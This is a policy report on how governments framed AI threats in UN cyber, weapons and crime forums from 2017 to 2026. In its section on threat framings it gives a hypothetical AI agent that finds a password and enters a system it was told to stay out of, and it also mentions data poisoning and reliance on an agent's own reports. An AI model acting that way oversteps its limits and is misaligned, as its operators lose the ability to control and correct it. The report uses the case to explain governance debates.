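# How states have described the threat from AI in United Nations cyber and security forums, 2017 to 2026

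## The forums, the records and the different threats that "AI" can mean

Since about 2017, artificial intelligence (AI) has come up in nearly all the United Nations bodies where governments discuss international security. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use "AI" as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve complex problems that previously required human cognition.

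Diplomats also use the term loosely. On 27 October 2025, three delegations spoke one after another in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. France talked about keeping AI in weapons under human control. Bangladesh warned that malicious use of new technologies could endanger national security. The Dominican Republic, which had recently signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia, said that automation must not mean exclusion and that progress cannot rest on inequality. The United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025), contains all three speeches, each concerned with a different danger. Here, "threat framing" means a speaker's account of what is dangerous about AI and who or what causes the harm.

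### Who meets where, and how they decide

All 193 member states sit in the First Committee, whose resolutions are not legally binding (UN News, 2018). Each session begins with a general debate, followed by thematic discussions and then action on draft resolutions. The First Committee is the only main committee of the Assembly entitled to verbatim records, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. Because the committee can vote, a majority can put a phrase into a resolution over the objection of a great power. In December 2025, for example, the Assembly adopted a First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons although Russia and the United States voted against it.

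The UN usually discusses cyber security under the term information and communications technologies, or ICTs. The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998, and from 2004 on it set up six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) and two Open-ended Working Groups (OEWGs), according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a volume from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Expert groups are small (the fifth had experts from 25 states), and the Secretary-General chooses their members with geographical balance in mind. Working groups are open to every member state. The first ran from 2019 to 2021 under the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, and the second from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Both kinds of group worked by consensus, so texts passed without a vote and any one state could block them. Four of the six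 expert groups and both working groups agreed on a report.

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced these temporary groups. Its first substantive session took place on 20-24 July 2026 (EU Cyber Direct, *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*). It works in five-year cycles, each with two phases of two years and a review conference. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), it meets for two weeks a year, one in plenary and one for thematic groups. It still makes all its decisions by consensus (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). Companies, campaign groups and academics can attend and speak, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, stresses that their role is strictly consultative. A single government can object to the accreditation of any of them.

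The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapons. The convention has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Their negotiating body is also called a Group of Governmental Experts, but this one is open to all parties. The parties instructed it to work and adopt its report by consensus, according to the *Final report* of their 2017 meeting (United Nations, 2017).

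Under that rule, a dispute over one word weakened the outcome of the convention's review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that the parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without a fixed legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

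The Security Council is the smallest forum and the only one with the power to bind every member state. It has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. Its work on AI has mostly consisted of debates. The United Kingdom convened a formal meeting in 2023, the United States another in 2024, and South Korea, then an elected member, a third in September 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, the South Korean meeting was not meant to produce a decision. Since individual members convene these meetings, the Council's record on AI depends in part on which states hold seats.

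Mandates matter as much as voting rules because they limit what delegates can usefully raise. The Geneva group looks at weapons mainly through international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. When the General Assembly held consultations on the same weapons in New York in May 2025, many states welcomed the chance to discuss their use by police and their acquisition by armed groups. The UN also separates military AI from civilian AI, and its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance may deal only with the civilian side, although many general-purpose AI models have both military and civilian customers. In the cyber talks, states agreed in 2021 that future dialogue should not duplicate the work of other UN bodies, and some governments later objected to discussing AI there on similar grounds.

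### What counts as evidence

Speeches are the most plentiful evidence of what governments think. For the second OEWG alone, Dominioni and Persi Paoli drew on 3,210 statements by states, 912 written statements and 198 working papers. Because a speaker needs nobody else's agreement, speeches are the best guide to the range of governments' worries, but a poor guide to how much a government would give up to act on them. Their exact wording is also not always certain, because the UN's online transcripts are produced by speech recognition software and carry a notice that they are not official records. The transcript for 27 October 2025 misspells Gafoor's surname in at least three ways, so word counts based on these files may be inaccurate.

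A working paper takes more effort. Its sponsors set out what they want other states to accept, often in draft legal language, and several governments may sign it together. A vote records a government's position only on a whole resolution. A delegation that supports most of the text but objects to one paragraph must still vote yes, vote no or abstain, though it can then give its reasons in a short national statement called an explanation of vote. Without that statement, a vote is hard to interpret. The United States supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and opposed the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues think that the change of administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the text all probably played a part, so the switch alone does not show that the United States had changed its view of the weapons.

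When a text is adopted without a vote, the equivalent is an explanation of position. The first OEWG arranged for a compendium of these, and the UN General Assembly noted a similar one when it endorsed the second OEWG's third progress report. They are easy to overlook but often worth reading, because a state that did not block a phrase can use one to say how it interprets that phrase.

Consensus text carries the most weight because no participating state blocked it. For the same reason, it records little of what people said in the room. The first OEWG is an example. Its agreed report and its Chair's summary are both in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021). The agreed section on threats has nine paragraphs. They cover military cyber capabilities, attacks on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power supply, and malicious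 activity that undermines trust in elections and public institutions, but they do not use the word "disinformation".

Lauber's summary, which he issued on his own responsibility, is more detailed than the consensus report. He wrote that some states feared interference in their internal affairs through information operations and disinformation campaigns. He also recorded a specific concern about "increasing automation and autonomy in ICT operations" and named machine learning among the developments that might expand the opportunities for attack. None of this appears in the agreed paragraphs. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) compares the two texts and concludes that the debate on disinformation, election interference and the stockpiling of software vulnerabilities was much richer than the consensus report suggests.

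In his summary, Lauber wrote "some States" without saying which or how many, and warned that his account might not reflect every delegation's contribution. The summary shows that a concern came up, but not how widely governments shared it. Neither text explains why they differ.

A single objection can keep a threat out of an agreed text, for reasons that have little to do with whether states believe in the threat. The objector may think the subject belongs in another forum, or may fear that a rival will exploit the wording. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many states in the second OEWG showed interest in a UN repository of cyber threats, but the proposal was left out of the 2023 progress report because of worries that governments would politicise it. The report included a more general passage on unequal capacities instead. The weapons talks also leave a record of discussion beyond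 what states agreed. The second part of the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* starts where the agreed conclusions stop.

Any government can block wording in a consensus report, so the omission of a threat is weak evidence that states were unconcerned about it. A new phrase is much stronger evidence, but only that no government thought it worth blocking.

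### Four framings and three cases

Most of what governments have said about AI and security fits one of four framings.

- **Misuse** is harm that a person, group or state does by deliberately using a working AI system as a tool.
- **Autonomy** is a system's ability to select and carry out actions without a person deciding each one. As a threat framing, it locates the danger in handing certain decisions to a machine at all.
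- **Loss of control** is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.
- **Unequal access** locates the danger in the uneven spread of AI, computing power and skills. States without them are easier to attack, or come to depend on the states and companies that have them.

The first threat is misuse, as when a criminal gang uses a language model, a program that generates text, to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The model lets the gang write fluently in languages that none of its members speak. It does what its users ask, and the harm comes from their purpose. Diplomats often call AI in this role a "force multiplier" because it makes an existing kind of attack faster, cheaper or larger. The cyber forums have a settled formula for such cases. In 2021 states agreed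 that their concern was "the misuse of such technologies, not the technologies themselves", and in the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) they again described technologies as neutral.

In the second case, an army launches a munition that circles over an area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, and dives on a vehicle that fits. No person chose that vehicle. Bruun and colleagues give the common description of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The soldiers who launched it may have obeyed every order and the munition may have worked as intended, so there may have been no misuse. Critics are troubled that a machine made the final choice to use force.

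The third case, loss of control, involves no attacker or battlefield. A company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps on its own, to repair some software and to stay inside one test system. The agent finds a password, uses it to enter a second system where the repair is easier, and carries on working. If an engineer notices and shuts it down within a minute, this is a fault. It becomes loss of control when the engineers cannot reliably stop the agent or undo what it has done. The 2021 formula does not obviously cover this case, because nobody has misused the agent.

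The second and third cases both raise questions about human control, but different ones. For the munition, the question is how much of the choice to attack a particular target must rest with a person, and when. In 2025 most states in the Geneva group supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan held that humanitarian law already implies such a requirement, while the United States saw the phrase as useful guidance and not an existing obligation. A government can give up this kind of control deliberately by buying the weapon, and a critic can say that human control was absent even if the munition destroys exactly the vehicle its commander hoped it would find.

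The agent is under control if people can notice, correct and stop what it does, even if nobody approves each step. The company wanted a program that works alone, and an agent that takes ten thousand unsupervised actions within its limits is under control in this sense. A rule that a person must confirm every strike would address most of the worry about the munition, but the same rule does much less for the agent if the person confirming its steps knows only what the agent reports.

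The two meanings can apply to the same machine, such as a munition that attacks the wrong side and ignores the signal to abort. They also share vocabulary. Bruun and colleagues list the loss of human control, "especially in the context of the use of force", among the challenges in the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. A search for "loss of control" in UN records therefore returns speeches about both weapons and runaway software, which a reader can tell apart only by context.

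Unequal access is a threat even without an attack, because a ministry that cannot detect intrusions is already exposed. In the second OEWG, many states, particularly in the Global South, said that gaps in cyber capacity make other threats worse and are themselves a threat to common security.

### Where the record stood in 2017

This report starts in 2017 because of two events that year. In June the fifth expert group on ICTs ended its fourth and last session in New York without a report. Its members had considered several drafts, one of them on the final day, according to the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017). Canada's foreign ministry told IT World Canada that some members had rejected language affirming existing provisions of the UN Charter, and The Cipher Brief also attributed the breakdown to disagreement over fundamental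 legal rules.

Neither account mentions AI. The threats that Persi Paoli and colleagues list from the four earlier groups include terrorist use of the internet, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cloud computing, but not AI.

Five months later, on 13-17 November, the expert group on autonomous weapons held its first meeting in Geneva, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill of India. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025) reports that eighty-six countries took part, after three years of informal meetings. The participants agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Even here, the official subject was "emerging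 technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", not "artificial intelligence".

The formal expert talks of 2017 dealt with autonomy in one class of weapon, while the established list of cyber threats did not include AI. After the fifth cyber expert group failed to agree on a report in June 2017, the cyber process split between a sixth expert group and the first Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which worked in parallel until 2021.

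## AI as an aid to cyberattack: the cyber working groups and the Global Mechanism

The first OEWG left AI out of the threats it agreed on in 2021, and only Lauber's summary mentioned machine learning. The sixth and last expert group also reported in 2021 and, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, reaffirmed that "serious ICT threats identified in previous reports persist". Their account of the report does not mention AI.

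The second OEWG held eleven sessions between 2021 and 2025, in four cycles that each ended with a consensus report. In the first progress report, in 2022, states noted that "new and emerging technologies" were enlarging the attack surface, the number of points where an intruder can try to get into a system. These technologies may include AI, but they also include internet-connected cameras and cloud storage. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that in the early stages delegates often spoke of AI and quantum computing in forward-looking terms. Delegates' more immediate worries included attacks on essential services, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and the spread of regional wars into computer networks.

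### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. At the working group's next session, its fourth, El Salvador, Germany, Singapore, Mauritius and Kenya discussed the new products.

Most speakers in this second cycle worried that language models would make familiar offences easier to commit. El Salvador, France and Ireland raised cybercrime, and Bangladesh, Kenya and Mauritius raised misinformation. Both concerns belong to the misuse framing.

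Two other concerns from 2023 do not fit that framing as well. El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan and France raised autonomous decision-making, and Germany and Australia raised bias in the data used to train language models. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe both as novel threats, unlike the older crimes that AI might aggravate. Their chapter mentions autonomous decision-making only in a phrase, so it is unclear whether the five delegations meant a program that picks its own targets inside a network or officials who let software make decisions for them. In either case, the system's decisions could cause harm, and bias could do so even if nobody intended it.

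Speeches became more technical over the next two years. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort them by the effect that delegates expected AI to have:

- **Easier entry.** Malaysia, and later Germany and Portugal, said that new technologies let less capable people carry out attacks.
- **Speed and scale.** Japan, El Salvador and Croatia spoke about faster and more numerous attacks, including the use of AI to generate malicious software.
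- **Deception.** Bangladesh and Ghana spoke about influence operations and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people.
- **New weak points.** El Salvador, Kenya and the United Kingdom said that AI systems themselves could have flaws that attackers exploit.

Delegates also argued that AI would help defenders. Malaysia, the United States, Israel and South Africa spoke about detecting and responding to attacks, while Uruguay, Switzerland and Albania mentioned monitoring networks for unusual activity. Defenders can also use programs that find software flaws to check their own software. According to the chapter, none of these states claimed to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The later negotiations did not try to settle the question.

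### The objection that AI belonged elsewhere

Some governments did not want the working group to discuss AI at all. China objected at the fourth session and again at the fifth, where Russia and Nicaragua, speaking for a group of like-minded states, joined it. They argued that discussing AI took the group beyond its mandate and into the work of other UN processes. Russia and China spoke often about threats over the life of the group. Russia spoke 44 times, more than any other delegation, and China 22 times.

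The mandate only partly supports the objection. The General Assembly had told the group to keep studying "existing and potential threats in the sphere of information security", and it named data security as an example. It did not mention AI or ransomware, yet the group spent a great deal of time on ransomware. The mandate seems wide enough to cover AI's effects on the security of computer networks, but a debate about bias in training data, or about rules for companies that build AI models, is harder to fit in. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, takes a stricter view and writes that the OEWG had no mandate to address AI.

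Governments on all sides invoked the mandate when it suited them. In the first cycle, the European Union and the United Kingdom criticised a Chinese proposal on data security, and part of the disagreement was whether the OEWG had a mandate to discuss it. Australia, the European Union and the Netherlands pointed to the separate UN committee that was then negotiating a cybercrime treaty. In 2024, Russia, North Korea and Nicaragua's group complained that the OEWG was straying from its task again, this time over cryptocurrency. The objection to discussing AI is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous these governments thought it was.

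Russia gave a further reason when the group adopted its Final Report in July 2025, although it joined the consensus. In the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), it expressed disappointment at attempts to "split" the information security agenda into supposedly independent topics such as AI. Its complaint also covered quantum computing, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection), ransomware, undersea cables and low-orbit satellites. Russia said that the practice would increase technological inequality between states, at the expense of those that need technical help.

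The like-minded group's statement, which eleven states including China, Iran and Russia supported, does not mention AI. It focuses on the lack of progress towards legally binding obligations and on limits to the role of non-governmental organisations. The group may still have held the 2023 objection, but it did not repeat it when the text became final.

States that wanted AI in the report had answered the objection mainly through its wording. States recorded in the Final Report that they had considered threats "through this specific lens", meaning ICT threats in the context of international security. In the paragraph on technology, they described AI in terms of its possible implications for the use of ICTs in that context. A government could accept this wording without conceding that a cyber forum may discuss AI in general.

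### What states agreed in July 2025

Paragraph 26 of the Final Report, in the text the United Nations issued on 11 July 2025, is the main agreed statement on AI in the cyber talks. States began from the premise that "technologies are neutral in and of themselves" and that AI and quantum computing are expanding development opportunities. They noted that the changing properties of these technologies could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. They described large language models and other generative models as offering "exponential opportunities", but also as having "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. The paragraph ends with post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. A shorter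 paragraph after it links AI, cloud computing and the Internet of Things to data protection, because all three accumulate data.

The consensus texts changed mostly in their level of detail. In 2021 states expressed concern about the misuse of technologies and did not name AI as a threat. In 2022 they blamed unspecified "new and emerging technologies" for a larger attack surface. In 2025 they named a type of model and two things that attackers make with it, while keeping the 2021 premise that the danger comes from the user. Persi Paoli and colleagues contrast paragraph 26 with the technology paragraph of the 2023 progress report. They think the newer approach fared better in negotiation because it let delegations acknowledge both risks and benefits without sounding alarmist.

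The chapter also says that during the last cycle states stopped seeing AI and quantum computing primarily as "threat multipliers" and began to describe them as neutral technologies with both civilian and military uses. The examples in its footnotes make a change of view look less likely. South Korea, Italy, Nigeria and Pakistan are cited both among the delegations that called AI a threat multiplier and among those that called it neutral, and for South Korea both references are to the same meeting. The two descriptions are compatible, since a neutral technology can still increase the harm that a hostile user can do. "Neutral" was probably the word negotiators could agree on, while "threat multiplier" remained the usual term, as it did a year later in the Global Mechanism.

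Cuba was the only delegation in the compendium to contest the premise. It wanted the record to show that there was "no common understanding on the supposed neutrality of ICTs", but did not explain its objection. The premise does fit poorly with the rest of the paragraph. If only the user matters, states have little reason to ask for safe AI systems and safe training data, since both requests concern how people build the technology. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because of references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but not from this one.

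The section on threats does not mention autonomous decision-making, in those words or any equivalent, although five states had raised the point two years earlier. The nearest word in the paragraph is "safety", since an unsafe system might include one that does something its owner did not want, but states did not define it. The paragraph also no longer mentions bias. It still mentions training data, but as something to protect from attackers and no longer as a source of unfair results.

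There is no sign in the record that any state fought hard over autonomy. El Salvador, one of the five states that had raised it, listed the passages on threats that it regretted losing from the Final Report. The list covered the combined use of cyber operations and conventional weapons, the link between crime and international security, a list of critical sectors and a people-centred approach to ransomware, but not autonomy. Germany, Czechia and France did not file national statements in the compendium, and the EU's joint statement expressed regret only about international law. Japan filed nothing. The point may have been dropped because its sponsors cared more about other things or thought a cyber forum was a poor place for it.

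In the Final Report, states also used more cautious wording on AI than on ransomware or critical infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as power and health care.

| Subject | How states introduced it | Effect they described | Response they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | "serious concern" at the increase in attacks | attacks "may have cascading national, regional and global effects" | protect infrastructure that crosses borders |
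| Ransomware | "particular concern" | it "causes harm, disrupts essential services" and may affect international peace and security | pursue the attackers, target their software and cut off illicit finance |
| AI | "It was also noted" | models have "reduced barriers to entry", with implications that "could potentially" follow | keep AI systems and training data safe and secure |

States described the damage ransomware was already causing and measures against those responsible. About AI, they stated as fact only that it has made attacks easier to attempt, and their response included no measures against the attackers.

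This difference in wording matches a difference in evidence. In the last cycle, delegates described cases from their own countries: the ransomware attack on Slovakia's land registry, the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, an intrusion into Albania's health care system, and an attack that interrupted benefits and pensions for 1.7 million people in Germany. Persi Paoli and colleagues attribute none of the incidents on their list to AI. Attackers may still have used it, because a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a phishing message. The Final Report's account of AI therefore rested on what attackers could now do, while its account of ransomware also drew on known attacks.

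### AI systems as something to protect

States in these debates usually discuss AI as an aid to attackers, but some have also asked for AI systems themselves to be kept safe from attack. El Salvador and Kenya spoke about the security of AI systems as early as 2023, and the United Kingdom followed in the third cycle. Their concern is that an attacker who interferes with a model that sorts a hospital's scans or flags fraud for a bank may do as much damage as one who breaks into the database. One method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds false examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns.

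In July 2026 several governments raised the security of AI systems themselves at the Global Mechanism. Mexico said its concerns went beyond malicious use and covered the whole life of an AI system, including the security of the model, the integrity of its data, its suppliers and the ability to respond when something goes wrong. It described AI as a layer on which critical infrastructure increasingly depends. Colombia asked for protective measures against attacks on AI systems. Estonia mentioned manipulation and poisoning, and said that every government service or bank that adopts AI gives attackers another target. All three statements are in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the automatic transcript of the meeting on the afternoon of 20 July.

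Iran used a war as its example, telling the plenary the next morning that the United States and Israel had combined physical and cyber attacks on its telecommunications facilities, data centres and AI infrastructure, and that it had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day in February 2026. These are Iran's claims, and the United States did not discuss them in its statement. Iran listed AI among its damaged national assets, alongside banks and fuel distribution, and did not treat it as a special category.

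This argument brings AI closer to the critical infrastructure debate, where states have agreed most. States can accept it without deciding whether AI is dangerous, because even a government that believes AI is wholly beneficial has good reason to want its own systems protected.

### The first plenary, July 2026

The Global Mechanism inherited the OEWG's reports and unresolved disagreements. At its organisational session in March 2026, delegates named AI-driven risks alongside ransomware, supply-chain attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Chile said there that AI and "the automation of cyber operations" were changing the nature of threats (UN transcript, *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

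The substantive plenary met from 20 to 24 July under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. The debate on threats, the first substantive item, ran into a second day because so many delegations wanted to speak. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, produced a summary with AI tools and checked it, but warns that it may still contain errors. The summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, lists the main concerns as ransomware, critical infrastructure, AI and quantum computing, state proxies, commercial hacking tools and disinformation. Speakers described AI as a force multiplier that speeds up attacks, automates the search for software flaws, makes deception more convincing and helps attackers who have few resources. UNIDIR cites France, Japan and Brazil as examples.

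Much of this repeated what delegates had said in the OEWG, but more urgently, especially about software flaws. To break into a system, an attacker usually needs a flaw that its owner has not yet fixed. Defenders rely on having time to install the fix after a flaw is discovered and before someone writes working code to exploit it. The European Union said that new AI models were helping attackers to exploit such flaws almost as soon as they came to light. Italy said that AI finds vulnerabilities and produces the code to exploit them at a pace "incompatible with traditional cyber response". If they are right, AI makes installing fixes a less effective defence, as well as changing the number of attacks. Neither delegation supported its claim with a case or a measurement.

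Other delegations applied the force-multiplier idea to their own circumstances. The Pacific island states, in a joint statement read by Tonga, listed faster and more accessible attacks and criminals' abuse of AI tools. Vanuatu said that the shift from ransomware towards AI-enabled risks, which it had pointed out in March, had accelerated in the four months since. It said that in a country repeatedly hit by cyclones and earthquakes, a fabricated evacuation notice or false weather warning could send people towards danger, making synthetic content "a safety-of-life issue". South Africa blamed AI for a dramatic increase in the scale, frequency and sophistication of attacks.

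Australia's concerns extended furthest beyond computer networks. According to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) for the morning of 21 July, Australia worried that AI makes it easier to spread propaganda and to prepare physical strikes by helping with planning and target selection. These concerns are close to those raised at the weapons talks in Geneva, but in Australia's account the person who wants the strike remains in charge throughout.

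The Netherlands and Greece raised autonomy again in 2026, and they also presented AI as an attacker's tool. The Netherlands said that the growing use of AI agents was accelerating the threat. Greece warned of "autonomous cyber tools" and of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and expected their abilities to become widely available soon. Autonomous decision-making had been described in 2023 as a novel threat, separate from cybercrime, but the two governments treated autonomy as a feature that makes criminal use more effective. Neither discussed the possibility that an agent could harm the people who launched it.

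Bias came up again when Botswana said that biased algorithms could automate discrimination both at home and globally. Its statement, which was as much about human dignity as about security, also covered deepfakes, surveillance and data theft.

States differed on what to do. Türkiye offered the most developed plan. It singled out advanced general-purpose models because they can write code, find security flaws and carry out large-scale social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It asked the Global Mechanism to consider shared assessments of AI-enabled risks, voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying the most capable models, rules for responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities, structured exchange of information about incidents, and closer links with international work on AI governance.

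Two of these five measures concern the companies that build the models, which the cyber forums had barely discussed in connection with AI. The established norms address the conduct of states, so a norm on who may use a sensitive model would in practice ask governments to influence what private developers sell. Türkiye added that the measures should not duplicate other UN processes or hinder legitimate civilian use.

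New Zealand and Estonia proposed tighter limits on the discussion of AI. New Zealand said that several UN processes were already dealing with AI, including its governance, and that the Global Mechanism should confine itself to building a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Estonia said that the forum was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance, but should not ignore AI where it "clearly falls within our mandate". This was the fullest reply to China and Russia, because it accepted their point about duplication while still making the case for a narrower discussion of AI. Estonia acted on this position by organising a technical briefing on frontier AI and the cyber threat landscape during the week, with Latvia and the research firm Oxford Information Labs.

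Zimbabwe had supported the like-minded group's statement in July 2025, but it told the plenary that the malicious use of AI was reshaping the threat landscape. Iran, another member of the group, wanted the Global Mechanism to give due attention to the threats that states had already identified, such as false accusations and the power of internet platforms, before adding new areas. Cuba's list of threats on 20 July began with offensive cyber capabilities and doctrines that would permit force in reply to a cyberattack. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a report on the plenary in the Russian daily Kommersant, has a similar emphasis. It gives the authorities' view that the greatest danger lies in using ICTs to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs.

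The United States did not mention AI in its statement on threats. It spoke about putting the eleven existing norms into practice, rejected new binding agreements and promised to identify states that attack others. An omission in one speech is weak evidence of a policy, but it means that neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, led on this subject in the cyber forums.

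Delegations still had more vivid examples of harm from ransomware than from AI. Tonga described how an attack in June 2025 had encrypted the medical records of its entire population and forced hospitals back to pen and paper. Costa Rica recalled the attacks that had disrupted its government in 2022. Delegations that wanted to discuss AI increasingly connected it to such attacks. Colombia said that AI makes ransomware campaigns more precise and harder to detect, an argument that allows a government to raise AI without asking others to change their priorities. On the morning of 21 July, Ghana kept to the balance of the Final Report, telling the plenary that AI and quantum computing offered opportunities as well as security challenges, according to the UN transcript.

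### What the thematic groups will take up

Any practical work on AI will probably fall to the Global Mechanism's two dedicated thematic groups. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*, one group addresses specific challenges in ICT security and can draw on technical experts, and the other concerns capacity-building. In July, governments disagreed about what the first group should discuss. South Africa wanted AI-driven threats among the priorities for its first meeting. Italy proposed the connection between AI and cybersecurity, along with ransomware and non-state actors. South Korea and Germany preferred ransomware and critical infrastructure, which they thought had the broadest support. New Zealand and Kiribati wanted a short list, whatever the topics.

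China objected to having the Chair select the topics that had attracted more support, arguing that this would turn consensus "into a certain kind of voting". Because states had never agreed on a precise mandate for the first group, it said, they should either reach consensus on particular topics or let every country raise the questions it considers important. China did not mention AI here, but the principle would also apply to AI.

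States disagreed over which experts could take part. EU Cyber Direct reports that objections from governments excluded more than half of the organisations that applied for accreditation in the first round. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which the EU accuses of supporting Russian cyber operations. Russia objected to four organisations whose contributions Italy said it had used in its own statement. These exclusions matter particularly for AI, because companies and research groups hold much of the knowledge about what the newest models can do. Egypt, whose representative helps to run the first group, told the plenary that discussing threats without a relevant pool of experts would be a waste of time.

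López circulated a proposal for the topics at the end of August, a letter on the pool of experts in September and guiding questions in November. According to UNIDIR, Australia and Egypt co-facilitate the first group, on "Emerging ICT threats and impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". Malaysia and the Netherlands co-facilitate the second, on the basic capacities that states need to protect such infrastructure. Like "new and emerging technologies" in 2022, the first title is broad enough to include AI but does not name it. It also ties the experts' contributions to critical infrastructure, a subject on which governments already agree.

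According to UNODA, the two groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, so neither had met by 5 December. Any recommendation they make on AI would still have to go to the plenary, where a single government can block it.

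## Crime and terrorism: AI in the hands of non-state groups

While the second OEWG was debating language models, another UN body, the Ad Hoc Committee, was negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The committee was open to all member states and worked on the treaty from 2022 to 2024 under the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to take effect, according to *UN General Assembly adopts Convention against Cybercrime*, a note from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

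The cyber working groups dealt mostly with how states should behave towards one another, while the convention deals with crime. Governments that join it must outlaw certain acts and help one another collect evidence. ChatGPT was released in the first year of the talks, so the negotiators had time to write AI into the text, but the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the convention.

### What the negotiators fought over

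The record does not show which governments, if any, wanted AI in the treaty. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) covers the last round of negotiations, which 155 states attended from 29 July to 9 August 2024. It lists the delegations that spoke but seldom what they said, so a passing remark about deepfakes would probably not appear in it.

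The report records the votes that governments forced. On 8 August Iran tried to remove a human rights safeguard and lost by 23 votes to 102, with 26 abstentions. It also tried to delete the words "without right" from the offences on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images. The phrase protects people with a lawful reason for an act, such as a police officer who handles such images as evidence. Iran lost those votes by 44 to 98 and 38 to 99. None of the proposals was about AI. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, an account by a civil society project on digital policy, also describes disputes over human rights and these two offences.

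The negotiators argued about how wide the treaty should be. Explanatory notes from UNODC, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, show that the draft still contained competing terms in brackets, among them "cybercrime" and the use of ICTs "for criminal purposes". Cybercrime can be read narrowly as attacks on computers, or widely as any crime committed with a computer, which would include almost every crime involving AI. The negotiators compromised on a short list of offences and a duty to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

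The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime defines ten groups of offences by what the offender does, such as illegally accessing a computer system, committing fraud, grooming, or sharing intimate images without consent. Under Article 4, if a state has already agreed to outlaw an act under another UN convention, it must also outlaw that act when someone commits it through a computer system. In the preamble, states express concern that such systems affect the "scale, speed and scope" of crime. Diplomats in the cyber forums make a similar point when they call AI a force multiplier.

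### Does the offence stay the same?

The drafting rests on the premise that a crime is the same crime whatever tool the offender uses, which many criminal lawyers would defend. A law against murder, for example, does not need to list weapons. If the premise holds for AI, the convention's omission of AI does no harm and may even be an advantage, since a list of technologies drawn up in 2022 would already look dated.

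Fraud best supports the premise that the treaty's offences apply whether or not a criminal uses AI. Suppose a gang clones the voice of a company's director and phones the accounts department to order a payment. Article 13 requires states to outlaw causing a loss of property by deceiving someone through a computer system, with dishonest intent to gain. The offence is the same whether an actor or a model produced the voice. Similarly, if an intruder uses a language model to write the code that breaks into a network, the offence is still the unauthorised entry. When the Assembly adopted the treaty, the head of UNODC, Ghada Waly, named online child sexual abuse, sophisticated scams and money laundering as its targets, according to Global Issues' *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024). AI can assist with all three, and two of them fit the premise well.

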